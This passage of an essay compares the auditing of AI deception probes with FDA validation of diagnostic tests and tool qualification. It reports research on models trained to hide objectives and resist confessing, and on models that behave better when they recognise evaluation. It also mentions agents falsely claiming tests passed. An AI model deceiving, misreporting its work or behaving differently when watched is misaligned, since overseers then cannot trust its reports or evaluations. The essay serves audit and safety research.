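The choice of limit can also greatly change the results. *AgentDecept* (2026) used one language model to read transcripts of AI agents at work and trained probes on that model's activations. The probe for falsification had a high AUC of 0.979. Its threshold was set from neutral turns, much like an LoB. The probe caught 56.8% of the transcripts that contained falsification when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when it allowed them on 1%.

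### What an amount of deception could mean

An LoD in medicine is a concentration, but 0.248 is a score. To convert it into an amount, the firm has to decide how to measure the amount of deception. It could use the share of a model's answers that are deceptive, the seriousness of each lie, or the share of tokens within an answer that are deceptive. The last option fits this probe best, because the probe averages over tokens.

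Suppose deceptive tokens score 0.90 on average and honest ones 0.10. An answer in which a fraction *f* of the tokens is deceptive will then score 0.10 + 0.80*f*, and it reaches the LoD when *f* is 0.185. In a 400-token answer, about 74 tokens would have to be deceptive. A coding agent needs only about five to falsely report "all the tests passed", which would raise the score by 0.01. Gupta and colleagues also warn that averaging can hide a short deceptive passage. The firm could instead score each answer by its highest-scoring passage, but it would then need a new LoB, because that passage usually scores higher than the whole answer even when the answer is honest.

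The measuring range is the span of amounts over which a test meets all its performance goals. To find this range for pTau217, Fujirebio mixed high and low samples into 14 dilutions and measured each six times. The test passed if the average for every dilution was within 10% of a straight line. Results were linear from 0.037 to 11.326, and Fujirebio claimed the slightly narrower range of 0.047 to 10. The company also checked that very high concentrations did not produce misleadingly low readings, a known fault of this type of test.

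An audit firm could make a similar series by mixing deceptive passages into honest answers in known proportions. The scores might not follow a straight line, because a lie early in an answer can affect the activations for everything after it. The firm should also vary the length of the answers. Laboratories don't report a Lumipulse ratio for some readings outside the range, and the probe should likewise give no score to an answer much longer than any the firm has tested.

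### Interference from fiction and role-play

Interference occurs when something other than the target affects the result. Laboratories look for it by measuring the same sample with and without a suspect substance. Fujirebio added more than 70 substances to plasma, including common medicines and three Alzheimer's drugs that bind to amyloid. A substance passed if it changed the result by no more than 10%. In a separate study, the company added proteins closely related to the two target proteins, and the test barely responded to them.

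CLSI's *Interference Testing in Clinical Chemistry* (2018), known as EP07, offers a starting list of substances but does not claim to be complete. According to CLSI's *Interference Screening in Clinical Chemistry*, no practical strategy can identify every substance that interferes.

Fiction and role-play are obvious likely causes of false alarms in a deception probe. Natarajan and colleagues found that the probe with the standard instruction pair flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. It also flagged a truthful answer from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson in a scenario that encouraged it to protect the company. Gupta and colleagues found that two published probes had high false-alarm rates on honest material that superficially resembles deception, such as sarcasm.

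In a more systematic study, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models answer factual questions, both normally and while playing characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Most of the eight earlier probes separated the true answers from the characters' false ones quite well, but a probe could do this just by detecting the instruction to play a character.

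The researchers therefore placed both answers after the same character instruction, so that only the answer differed. On the Llama model, one probe's AUC fell from 0.862 to 0.438 and another's from 0.901 to 0.328. Both probes rated the true answer as the lie more often than not.

Another of their tests separated truth from obedience. The model had to put its answer to a sum in square brackets, but the correct answer appeared in round ones and the wrong answer in square ones. All the earlier probes except one had an AUC below 0.4, which suggests that they had partly learned to detect disobedience. (The exception gave reversed results on some of the other tests.)

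Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe on examples that included instructions to answer wrongly. It had an AUC of 0.976 on the characters and a perfect score on the obedience test. The perfect score was expected, because they had designed the training data to remove that problem. On a newer model, one of the earlier probes scored almost perfectly on all three of their tests for specific kinds of interference but had an AUC of 0.171 on the characters. The low AUC was due to some other interference that nobody has identified.

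The new probe would still be a poor choice for the example firm. Von Klinski and colleagues count a character's false statement as a lie even if the user asked for the character. The firm's definition requires an attempt to mislead the user, and a user who asks the model to play a flat-earther is not misled. A probe that reliably flags such answers would fail the firm's interference study, even though it works as its designers intended.

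For that study, the firm should add a fictional frame, a character or an unusual format to honest answers, testing each change separately. A reasonable pass mark would be that the share of honest answers the tool flags rises by less than one percentage point, because a single point matters so much under statement B.

### When two analysts disagree

Circuit analysis requires more choices from analysts than running a finished probe does. The main example in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) is a pair of peer-reviewed papers, from 2023 and 2024, that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. A 2025 paper found that both were partly right but that their methods had made the results impossible to compare. Peer review had not revealed the problem. Lan and colleagues call for a public platform where researchers post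 replications and failed results, and gradually turn what they learn into guidelines for auditors.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how large such disagreements can be. The study used GPT-2 small, an early language model, on one task, which was to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Mahale varied seven choices, including how to score connections inside the model, how to switch them off and how to measure the effect. Every option came from published software.

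One scoring method crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations. In more than half of these, no circuit met the selection rule, and 7,561 produced a claim. A fixed program turned each circuit into a claim of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act, which requires technical documentation for high-risk systems. Each claim listed the layers mainly responsible and classified the circuit by its number of components.

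If *N* is the number of claims and *n* the number that share a particular statement, the chance that two randomly chosen analyses disagree is

*F* = 1 − Σ *n*(*n* − 1) / [*N*(*N* − 1)],

where the sum runs over the different statements. Mahale found that *F* was 73.2%. The most common statement, which pointed to a widely distributed circuit in the early layers, accounted for 41.1% of claims. The next, with 28.5%, pointed to a small circuit in the late layers.

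Holding the measure of success constant, the most influential choice, still left 59.4% of pairs in disagreement. Holding the random seed or the wording of the prompts constant made almost no difference. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections, and two circuits matched on which examples they got right barely more often than chance would predict, so the circuits were not simply different descriptions of one mechanism.

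Much of the disagreement came from circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, 27.5% of pairs of discovered circuits disagreed, compared with 42.3% of pairs of random circuits, so circuit discovery does find real information. Without that adjustment, the discovered circuits had looked less stable than random ones, because very large random circuits touch every part of the model and always produce the same statement.

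Mahale proposes a rule, called filability, for deciding when a claim is stable enough to file. The analyst runs every defensible combination of settings and finds the share that supports the most common claim. The claim is filable if that share is at least 1 − α, where α is the tolerated disagreement. Even with α at 20%, the rule requires 80% agreement, nearly twice the 41.1% that Mahale found.

The 73.2% is not a reliable forecast for real audits because it comes from one small model and one task, and it gives every combination equal weight, although auditors would use some far more than others. One measure of success also supplied 52% of the surviving claims instead of the planned 25%. Mahale has registered a replication on a second small model but had not run it when the paper appeared in August. Frontier models are much larger, and nobody knows whether disagreement rises or falls with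 size.

The filability rule is more useful than the number, and it would suit the example probe. Under statement B, the firm could train 60 versions of the probe, one for each combination of five instruction pairs, three layers and four seeds, and have each version decide whether the model passes. With α at 5%, at least 57 of the 60 would have to agree. More disagreement could be acceptable under statement A, because reviewers read every flagged transcript.

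All 60 versions could agree and still be wrong, since they could all misjudge role-play in the same way. The reviewing body should also write the list of settings to vary, because a firm that chose its own could change only the seed and would probably pass easily.

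## Clinical validation: does the result hold where the test will be used?

A probe that scores the audit firm's own transcripts consistently may still fail on the conversations it will be used to audit. Makers of medical tests face a similar risk, so they also run a clinical study. They try the finished test on people like those it is meant for and compare each result with a reference standard.

FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) covers studies of tests with a yes-or-no result. The guidance isn't binding, but a test maker that doesn't follow it must satisfy the same law another way.

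### People, reference standard and cut-off

Participants should come from the population named in the intended use statement. They should include people at every stage of the disease, and people with other illnesses that might cause a wrong result. A study of only very healthy and very ill people leaves out the cases that are hardest to diagnose, which makes the test look more accurate than it is. Statisticians call this spectrum bias, and recruiting more people of the same kinds does not reduce it.

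The medical, laboratory and regulatory communities decide which method counts as the reference standard. It can combine several tests or include following patients to see what happens to them, but the new test's result must not influence it. People who read scans and slides for the reference standard should therefore not know that result, because someone who knows that a new blood test was positive may see disease in an ambiguous scan.

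The maker should fix the cut-off before the study starts, since a cut-off that suits one group of patients may not suit the next. *Diagnostic performance of an automated plasma p-tau217 chemiluminescent assay* gives an example from a Chinese memory clinic, where researchers chose two cut-offs for a blood ratio much like the Lumipulse one, aiming for 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The best values were 0.17 and 0.57 in a historical group, but 0.36 and 0.81 in a prospective group. A patient with a ratio of 0.6 would be positive under the older cut-offs and indeterminate under the newer ones.

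Every percentage should come with a 95% confidence interval. In an FDA example, a test detects 44 of 51 people who have the condition, which gives a sensitivity of 86.3% and an interval from 74.3% to 93.2%. The interval accounts only for chance in who took part, not for bias.

FDA's formulas also assume one sample per patient. An audit firm could easily violate this assumption by collecting 10,000 answers from a single model and counting them as 10,000 patients. If the example probe catches nine out of ten model organisms, the confidence interval for its detection rate is about 60% to 98%, no matter how many answers the firm collects from each organism.

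### When the comparison method may be wrong

When a reference standard is too expensive or invasive to use on everyone, FDA suggests using it on only some participants, such as everyone for whom the new test and a cheaper method disagree, plus a random sample of the rest. If no standard exists, an expert panel may be able to construct one from clinical criteria, ideally before anyone collects a specimen.

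Failing that, the maker has to compare its test with another imperfect one, and should report positive and negative percent agreement instead of sensitivity and specificity. Positive percent agreement is the share of the comparator's positives that the new test also finds positive, and negative percent agreement is the equivalent for negatives. They are calculated the same way as sensitivity and specificity, but have different names because the comparator's mistakes now count against the new test.

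Suppose 100 people out of 1,000 have a disease. An old test finds 80 of them and a new test finds all 100, and neither raises a false alarm. The new test's positive agreement with the old test is 80 out of 80, or 100%, but its negative agreement is 900 out of 920, or 97.8%, because the 20 extra cases look like false alarms. FDA warns that statistics cannot show whether poor agreement is due to errors in the new test or the old one. Two tests can also agree closely because they make the same mistakes.

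Makers have tried to get around this through discrepant resolution, in which they send only the disagreements to a third test and correct the table to match. FDA rejects this practice. The corrections can only raise the agreement, since nobody rechecks the cases where the two tests agree but may both be wrong. Statistical models can estimate accuracy without any reference standard, but several models can fit the same data equally well, which is the problem Mukundan and colleagues describe with hidden attributes.

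Human reviewers are not a reference standard for deception, because a deceptive answer can look honest. The audit firm should therefore report the example probe's results as agreement with reviewers, not as accuracy. Agreement would undervalue the probe where auditors need it most, because a correct flag on an answer that fooled the reviewers would count as an error.

Even with perfect reviewers, the firm could miscalculate the probe's sensitivity. Under statement A, reviewers read every flagged answer and a random sample of the cleared ones. Suppose the probe flags 600 of 10,000 answers, and 90 of those prove deceptive. Reviewers also read 940 of the 9,400 cleared answers and find three that are deceptive. Dividing 90 by 93 would give a sensitivity of 97%. But the sample covered only a tenth of the cleared answers, so the probe probably missed about 30 deceptive answers, and its sensitivity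 is nearer 90 out of 120, or 75%. Because that estimate depends on only three answers, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 94%.

### The Lumipulse study

Fujirebio set the two cut-offs for its Alzheimer's blood test on 208 stored samples, then tried them on 499 other people with signs of cognitive decline. For 152 of these people, the evidence of amyloid plaques was a PET scan, which shows plaques in the living brain. Two independent readers judged each scan blind, with a third to settle disagreements. For the other 347, the evidence was Fujirebio's own spinal fluid test. FDA's decision summary gives these results:

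| Blood test result | Scan or spinal fluid positive | Scan or spinal fluid negative |
|---|---|---|
| **Positive** | 201 | 18 |
| **Indeterminate** | 49 | 49 |
| **Negative** | 5 | 177 |

FDA's announcement of the clearance highlights two figures from this table. Plaques were present in about 92% of people with a positive result (95% interval 87.8% to 94.6%) and absent in about 97% of those with a negative one (93.9% to 98.8%). These are predictive values, the proportions of people with a given test result for whom that result is correct.

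The agreement figures depend on how the 98 indeterminate results, one patient in five, are counted. When they are left out, the test is quite accurate, with a positive agreement of 97.6% and a negative agreement of 90.8%. But FDA's 2007 advice is to keep such results and calculate both figures twice. Counting them as positive gives 98.0% and 72.5%, and counting them as negative gives 78.8% and 92.6%.

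The comparators have their own uncertainty. *Blood-based biomarkers for Alzheimer’s disease diagnosis*, a position paper from Italian neurologists and laboratory scientists, notes that studies have set the threshold for a positive PET scan from 13.5 to 24 on the standard scale for amyloid. FDA nevertheless reported predictive values, which its 2007 guidance rules out when the comparator isn't a reference standard, so it seems to have accepted both comparators as adequate evidence of plaques.

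The choice of comparator may have affected the results. Among people with indeterminate blood results, 31% of those scanned were positive, compared with 58% of those given the spinal fluid test. The groups came from different studies and nobody had both procedures, so the data cannot show whether the patients or the comparators caused the gap.

The test has performed less well elsewhere. *Ruling in, ruling out* describes a study of 1,767 people in five European groups, which used a different spinal fluid comparator. In that study, 77% to 90% of negative results were correct. In December 2025, seven months after clearance, Fujirebio told customers to stop using certain lots. According to FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Lumipulse G pTau217/BAmyloid 142 Plasma Ratio* (2026), laboratories could see too many positive and indeterminate results, or low specificity when results were compared with scans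 and spinal fluid. Fujirebio was still investigating the cause. Even a good clinical study covers only the lots and laboratories included in it, and later lots can perform differently.

### How prevalence changes a positive result

FDA cleared Lumipulse for people aged 50 or over who go to a specialist with signs of cognitive decline, not for screening healthy people. Fujirebio also tested 240 people with normal cognition, and 17.9% were positive. Among those aged 76 to 80, 46% were positive (13 of 28). Some of the people who tested positive may well have had plaques without symptoms, so these figures are not false-positive rates. In its 2007 guidance, FDA tells makers to report such results separately and not to label them "specificity", because these people fall outside the intended use.

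Predictive values also depend on how common the condition is, as with the example probe's flags. If *p* is the prevalence, meaning the share of people tested who have the condition, the chance that a positive result is correct is

sensitivity × *p* / [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)].

Suppose a test with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity is given to 10,000 people, 1% of whom have the condition. The test finds 95 of the 100 cases but also flags 495 of the 9,900 healthy people, so only 95 of the 590 positives, about 16%, are correct. If half of the people had the condition, 95% of the positives would be correct.

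In the Lumipulse study, 51% of participants had plaques. A positive result was 10.68 times as common in participants with plaques as in those without (the likelihood ratio). If that ratio held in a population where only 10% had plaques, about 54% of positive results would be correct, compared with 92% in the study.

A maker that wants to sell to family doctors therefore needs evidence from those doctors' patients. In August 2026, FDA cleared Elecsys pTau217, a blood test that Roche developed with Eli Lilly, for both primary and specialist care. *FDA Clears Roche's Single-Biomarker Elecsys pTau217 Blood Test for Alzheimer Disease* (Meglio, 2026) reports that the companies had checked the test's two cut-offs against PET scans in both settings. Results in an intermediate zone call for further testing. The test was the fourth Alzheimer's blood test to be cleared and the second within a week,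 according to the Alzheimer's Association (2026).

Researchers often test probes on sets of answers that are half deceptive and half honest. On such a set, 95% of the example probe's flags would be correct. If only 1% of answers in ordinary use were deceptive, 15% of its flags would be correct. Nobody knows the true rate of deceptive answers for a new model, so the firm should report the predictive value for several assumed rates.

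Estimating the deception rate from the probe's flags works badly when deception is rare. If the probe flags 117 of 2,000 answers and its specificity is 95%, about 1% of the answers are deceptive. But if its specificity is 94%, a completely honest model would produce about 120 flags, so 117 would be no evidence of deception.

### Contrived specimens and model organisms

Contrived specimens are samples made in the laboratory to contain a known amount of the target. FDA readily accepts them in analytical studies, such as the one for Fujirebio's limit of blank. For clinical performance, it normally wants natural specimens from patients, as in the 499-person study. It accepts contrived ones to fill gaps mainly when natural positives are too rare to collect, as with the least common germs on a test for many infections at once, or in an emergency, such as the start of the COVID-19 pandemic.

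This preference exists because contrived specimens tend to be too clean. A technician who adds a virus to healthy mucus leaves out the damaged virus particles, the antibodies and whatever else a sick patient's sample would contain. Stored natural specimens avoid this problem, and FDA may accept sensitivity and specificity claims based on them if the specimens represent the intended patients, including unclear cases.

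Model organisms resemble contrived specimens, and their planted flaws may also be too clean. Nearly all the evidence so far on how well auditors find hidden flaws comes from these models.

The best-known test appears in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues. They trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that score a model's outputs during training. The model learned 52 false beliefs about what reward models score highly, such as recipes that contain chocolate, even where it is inappropriate. Further training taught the model to hide its aim.

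Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three could examine its weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find the objective.

This study was properly blinded, but it tested only one model, the equivalent of a medical study with one patient. It had no clean models as healthy controls, so it could not show how often the same teams would "find" an objective in a model that had none. The training data also gave the successful teams an advantage that outside auditors may not have, because it included documents describing the false beliefs.

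Researchers have since tried newer tools on the same kind of model. *Diff Mining* (2026) looks for the tokens whose predicted probabilities changed most during fine-tuning. The tokens it found included "Kotlin", "chocolate" and "AI", which all match the planted beliefs. This is encouraging, but "chocolate" is easier to recognise as a clue for someone who already knows the 52 beliefs.

### Fifty-six models with planted flaws

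Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a much larger set of specimens in *AuditBench*. It has 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training the model on example conversations or on documents describing the behaviour. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, one of which also penalised confessions directly.

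An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. After each run it made ten guesses, and a second AI system judged whether any of them was right. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another model to write many varied text openings for the target to continue, without using the target's internals.

Tools that examined the target model's internals did worse than those that did not. With them, success rose from 40.2% to an average of 46.9% on models trained on documents and given the milder training against confession, but barely changed on models trained on conversations. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model, and steering the target's activations towards honesty reduced success to 22.3% overall.

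Some tools produced good clues that the agent failed to use, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. The agent might run the tool too rarely, fail to separate the clues from noise, or see a clue but not turn it into the right guess. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards, so a stronger agent might do better.

FDA's reviewers would probably object to *AuditBench* as a clinical study for several reasons. All 56 models have a planted flaw and the agent has to guess one, so the results include no equivalent of specificity. The researchers also refined their tools on 12 of the models and seem to have kept those models in the final averages, whereas Fujirebio used separate samples to set its cut-offs. The 896 runs per set of tools also covered only 14 different behaviours.

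The most useful finding for a regulator is that the results depend heavily on how researchers planted the flaw. The best tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs on models that were trained on documents and then given the milder training against confession. Its gains on models trained on conversations were modest and largely disappeared with the stronger training against confession. A firm that chose its own model organisms could therefore make almost any tool look good or bad. These models also pose a problem for the example probe because they play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. A probe that had learned to detect role-play might score well on them for the wrong reason.

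### The shortage of natural cases

Auditors also examine production models, but nobody has a full list of such a model's flaws, so auditors cannot count what they missed or calculate a success rate. Medical researchers can usually find patients with a confirmed diagnosis, but there are almost no confirmed cases of hidden goals that arose on their own in training.

The best reply is to start with the kinds of deception that evaluators can confirm. If a coding agent reports that it ran the tests, evaluators can check the logs to see whether it did. OpenAI's shelved GPT-6.1 Astra was not always honest about what it had done, so such cases do occur naturally. A panel could review logs, transcripts and any evidence that the model had the correct information, and reach a verdict without seeing the probe's score. This would be a constructed reference standard of the kind FDA allows. Developers could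 save confirmed cases, unclear ones and honest mistakes in an archive for testing audit tools.

This would support a narrower claim than the firm might want to make. Success at detecting false reports of completed work is little evidence that a tool can detect a concealed long-term goal. No log exists for such a goal, so auditors would still depend on model organisms. A tool deserves more trust if it finds flaws planted by several unrelated methods, and *AuditBench* suggests that many current tools would fail to do so.

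### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a blood sample, a language model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested, and a study of test conversations would then overstate how well it behaves in ordinary use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that the best model tested could distinguish test transcripts from real ones with an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, reports signs that the model recognised when it was being evaluated.

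Suppose a model deceives in 5% of ordinary conversations but answers honestly whenever it detects a test, which it does four times out of five. Only 1% of its test answers will be deceptive, and it would pass under statement B 64% of the time. A model that deceived in 5% of its test answers would almost certainly fail, because it would receive about 185 flags and the limit is 120.

The example probe has this problem even though it uses the model's internals, because it scores the activations behind each answer. If the model answers honestly during the test, the probe has no deception to detect, however accurate it is. A tool that could find a stored goal, even when the model wasn't acting on it, would be less exposed to this problem, but the results on sparse autoencoders above show that a reliable one is still far off.

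A model that behaves differently when tested is partly like a patient whose blood pressure rises when a doctor measures it. Doctors deal with this by sending the patient home with a monitor. An audit could similarly replace invented test conversations with real ones, taken with permission from earlier use of the developer's models, so that the model has fewer clues that it is being tested. But real conversations seldom involve the high-stakes situations that worry auditors most, and a replay is less convincing when the model has to use live tools.

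Interpretability methods can also help show whether a model behaves well because it recognises that it is being tested. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic's researchers identified internal representations linked to recognising a test and suppressed them. Misaligned behaviour increased in some cases, so the model's apparent good behaviour had partly depended on recognising the test. However, suppression alters the model, so the version tested this way is not the one users will get. A sensible requirement would be to report the probe's results with and without suppression, and to treat a large gap as a reason not to rely on the results without it.

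### Would acting on the audit help?

FDA noted in its announcement that a false positive on Lumipulse could lead to unnecessary treatment for Alzheimer's, and a false negative could delay effective treatment. The 499-person study measured how often these errors occur. It did not test clinical utility, which would require a trial comparing patients whose doctors used the blood test with patients whose doctors did not.

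An audit would have utility if developers made better decisions about models with its result than without it. Even an accurate audit has no utility if none of its possible results would change the decision. Suppose a board thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model deceives in one answer out of 100, and a 90% chance that it is honest. Suppose also that releasing a deceptive model would be 20 times as bad as holding back an honest one. The board should then release the model only if the chance of deception is below 1 in 21, or 4.8%.

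Under statement B, an honest model passes 98% of the time and the deceptive one 64% of the time. After a pass, the chance of deception falls from 10% to

0.10 × 0.64 / (0.10 × 0.64 + 0.90 × 0.98) = 6.8%,

which is still too high. The board should hold the model back whether it passes or fails, so it gains nothing from the audit. With a starting chance of 6%, a pass would bring the figure down to about 4%, and the same audit would be worth having.

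Companies cannot randomly assign frontier models to release or restriction, but researchers could run smaller trials. *AuditBench* already resembles such a trial, because it compares an investigator's success with and without each tool. A trial for release decisions could ask mock boards to judge a mix of clean models and model organisms, give half of the boards the probe's report, and count the wrong decisions in each group.

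The mock boards should also be free to order other checks. Mukundan and colleagues point out that the effect of using a score includes how people and institutions respond to it. For example, a board that sees a clean report from the probe might cancel a slower investigation that would have found the problem.

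## Qualifying a measurement tool for regulatory decisions

Companies also take some measurements only as evidence about another product. In a trial of a heart implant, for example, patients might fill in a questionnaire about their symptoms. The questionnaire doesn't diagnose anyone and may never need clearance, but FDA's reviewers still have to decide whether to trust its results. If they started from scratch in every trial, each company would have to prove again that the same questionnaire works.

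FDA therefore lets developers prove a tool once, through a process it calls qualification. An audit firm is in much the same position as the questionnaire's developer, because it produces evidence about a model that someone else wants to release.

### The two programmes

The Medical Device Development Tools (MDDT) programme covers tools for evaluating devices. Companies, universities, consortia and government bodies can apply for free, according to FDA's *Medical Device Development Tools (MDDT)*.

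FDA's *Qualification of Medical Device Development Tools* (2023) divides the process into two phases. In the proposal phase, the applicant describes the tool and its context of use, sets performance criteria with pass marks, and submits a plan for collecting evidence. FDA aims to reply in about 90 days. It favours tools for serious diseases and tools for new technology with no established assessment method. In the qualification phase, the applicant submits the data and FDA checks them against the agreed criteria. If the tool falls short, FDA can refuse to qualify it or suggest a different context of use.

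FDA wants evidence that the tool measures accurately and precisely, as well as several studies linking the measurement to the outcome of interest. A tool for one device may need less evidence than a tool for many types of device. FDA also considers how likely a wrong measurement is, how much harm it could do, and whether other evidence would catch it.

The second programme covers biomarkers, measurable characteristics of the body, such as blood pressure, that drug trials can use. FDA began qualifying biomarkers in 2007, and Congress wrote the process into section 507 of the Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act in 2016. Applicants send a letter of intent, then a qualification plan, then a full package of evidence. FDA aims to review these in three, six and ten months, but Pagliarulo (2025) notes in *Sluggish biomarker program offers FDA opportunity for reform* that the law doesn't require it to meet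 these targets.

Once FDA has qualified a tool, any company with access to it can use it within the context of use, and reviewers should accept it without asking for proof that it is suitable. The company must still show that its product is safe and effective, to the same standard. Companies can choose a different tool, and FDA may qualify several for the same purpose. Qualification doesn't permit anyone to sell the tool for diagnosing patients.

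### What a context of use contains

The context of use for a device tool has four parts. The first is what the tool measures, including its inputs and outputs. The second is who uses the tool, how they use it, and what role the result plays in the regulatory decision. The third is the phases of product development in which the tool applies. The fourth is the tool's limits, such as the patients or conditions for which it is suitable.

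A qualified tool's role in the decision can be small. In May 2024, FDA qualified an Apple Watch feature that estimates how much of the time a person is in atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. FDA accepts the estimate as a secondary measure of effectiveness in studies of cardiac ablation devices, which treat the condition by scarring small areas of heart tissue. DiMe, a digital medicine society, points out that the feature cannot establish a device's safety or effectiveness by itself. This is partly because FDA typically wants these studies to count other abnormal rhythms too.

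Limits can also reflect gaps in the research. Injured muscle releases some of the same enzymes as an injured liver, so a trial participant with a muscle disease may appear to have liver damage from the drug. FDA's *Drug Development Tool Qualification Determination* (2025) accepts another enzyme, glutamate dehydrogenase (GLDH), to help in these cases. Investigators should use it with the standard liver tests, and FDA warns that researchers have not studied it in people who already have liver disease.

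### An AI tool for scoring liver biopsies

The qualified tool most like the example probe is AIM-NASH, software from the company PathAI. It helps pathologists score liver biopsies in trials of drugs for MASH, a severe fatty liver disease formerly called NASH. Several experts usually score each biopsy independently, which takes time, and their scores vary. FDA (2025) announced in December that AIM-NASH was the first AI drug development tool it had qualified.

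The European Medicines Agency (EMA), the EU's drug regulator, had qualified the software earlier that year. EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) describes the evidence in more detail. PathAI trained the scoring models on scores from ten expert liver pathologists. It tested them on two sets of slides kept out of training, against pass marks fixed in advance, and then locked the software before validating it.

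In the clinical validation, the reference was a panel of two pathologists, with a third to settle disagreements. PathAI compared how well AI-assisted scores and individual pathologists' scores agreed with the panel, using weighted kappa, which allows for chance agreement and gives partial credit for near misses. The assisted scores were no worse, within a margin set in advance, for fat and scarring. They were better for inflammation and swollen liver cells, the two features on which pathologists disagree most. FDA described the overall result more modestly, saying that the assisted scores agreed with the experts about as well as individual pathologists' scores did.

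These results show that the software agrees with pathologists, not that its scores are accurate. Software that learns from pathologists and is judged by them will probably repeat any mistakes they share. That is tolerable here because the trials already rely on pathologists' scores, so the software only has to match them, but matching human reviewers is not enough for a deception probe.

Both regulators require a pathologist to review the slide and accept or reject the software's scores. EMA's context of use also specifies the slide scanner, which PathAI's proposed wording omitted.

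### Few tools and long waits

FDA's list shows 21 device tools qualified between October 2017 and February 2026. They include patient questionnaires, simulations of how implants heat up in an MRI scanner, and a rubric for rating cybersecurity flaws. FDA's *Medical Device Development Tool (MDDT) Summary of Evidence and Basis of Qualification* dates Apple's submission to 21 December 2023, just over four months before FDA qualified the feature. That period probably excludes the proposal phase.

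The biomarker programme has been much slower. Collins, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Hurry Up and Wait*, found that it had accepted 61 projects by July 2025 but qualified only eight biomarkers, most of them before the 2016 law. Thirty projects had not got past the letter of intent. The median times were:

| Step | FDA's target | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| FDA reviews the letter of intent | 3 months | 6 months |
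| Applicant prepares the qualification plan | None | 32 months |
| FDA reviews the plan | 6 months | 14 months |

Reviews of letters of intent did not speed up after FDA published its final guidance in November 2020. The 12 letters submitted since then took a median of 13.4 months to review.

FDA qualified three biomarkers in November and December 2025, its first since 2018, bringing the total to 11, according to AgencyIQ's *At Friends of Cancer Research meeting, excitement over novel cancer biomarkers*. FDA took over 23 months to review the full package for one of them, GLDH, compared with a target of ten months. PathAI sent its letter of intent for AIM-NASH in April 2020, more than five and a half years before FDA qualified the software.

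A related programme for clinical outcome assessments, which measure how patients feel and function in drug trials, has a similar record. Yang, Bousnina and colleagues (2025), in *Has FDA’s Drug Development Tools Qualification Program Improved Drug Development?*, found that FDA had qualified seven of the 86 assessments submitted. All seven applications predated the 2016 law. FDA had rejected another assessment at the final stage, even though it had met all the earlier milestones. Pagliarulo reports that FDA had used only three of the seven when weighing the benefits and risks of new medicines, so even qualified tools may rarely be used.

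People who have been through the process attribute the delays to more than slow review. Michael Montalto, formerly PathAI's chief scientific officer, told a meeting in February 2026 that the company had not really understood what validation FDA would accept. Tala Fakhouri, a former FDA official, said the agency's drug and device centres send difficult AI submissions back and forth because neither has all the necessary expertise.

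Friends of Cancer Research's *Modernizing the FDA Biomarker Qualification Program* (2026) also describes weak incentives to seek qualification, because one applicant pays for the evidence but everyone can use it afterwards. A drug company can instead prove a biomarker within its own drug application, which may be faster and keeps the data private, although FDA's acceptance then generally covers only that drug. Companies are also unsure whether reviewers will rely on a qualified biomarker without asking for more evidence. Among other changes, the group proposes that FDA decide separately and early whether a tool measures reliably, before anyone has shown what the measurement means for patients. PathAI and several drug companies had staff in the working group and would benefit from an easier route, but FDA's own database also shows the delays.

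FDA accepts part of the criticism. In December 2025 it acknowledged that staff shortages cause delays, and Lowell Zeta, a deputy commissioner, told the February meeting that the agency was looking for ways to increase use of the programme. The next agreement on drug company fees, which begins in October 2027, should help, according to *Tiered, Risk-Based Approach Could Increase US FDA Biomarker Qualification Utility* in the trade publication Pink Sheet.

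### A context of use for the example probe

Qualification is a closer precedent for audit tools than clearance because it separates judging the tool from judging the product. An official body could accept the example probe as a way of finding deceptive answers and still object to releasing a model that the probe had not flagged. Developers and their boards would not each have to review the evidence for the probe from scratch.

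However, FDA's practice of letting companies choose among tools would be dangerous here. Under statement B, a model that deceives in one answer out of 100 passes 64% of the time. If its developer could run three qualified probes with independent errors and report only the best result, the model would pass 95% of the time. The developer should have to name its tools before testing and report every result.

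The probe's context of use could build on statement A:

> The probe is used on successive versions of one named family of language models, after training has finished and before release. The audit firm reads activations from one specified layer on the developer's computers. It does not need its own copy of the weights, but the developer must confirm that these are the weights it plans to release. The probe flags answers to a fixed set of test conversations for trained reviewers to read for signs of deception. The board committee may treat deceptive answers that reviewers confirm as a reason to restrict the model or delay its release, but it may not treat a lack of flags as a reason to release the model. The probe is used only on English answers of 50 to 1,000 tokens, excluding fiction and role-play. The result is void if the developer has used the probe's scores to train the model.

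The decision clause gives the probe a supporting role, much like the Apple feature's. If the developer has agreed to follow it, the clause also binds the board, which statement A could not do by itself.

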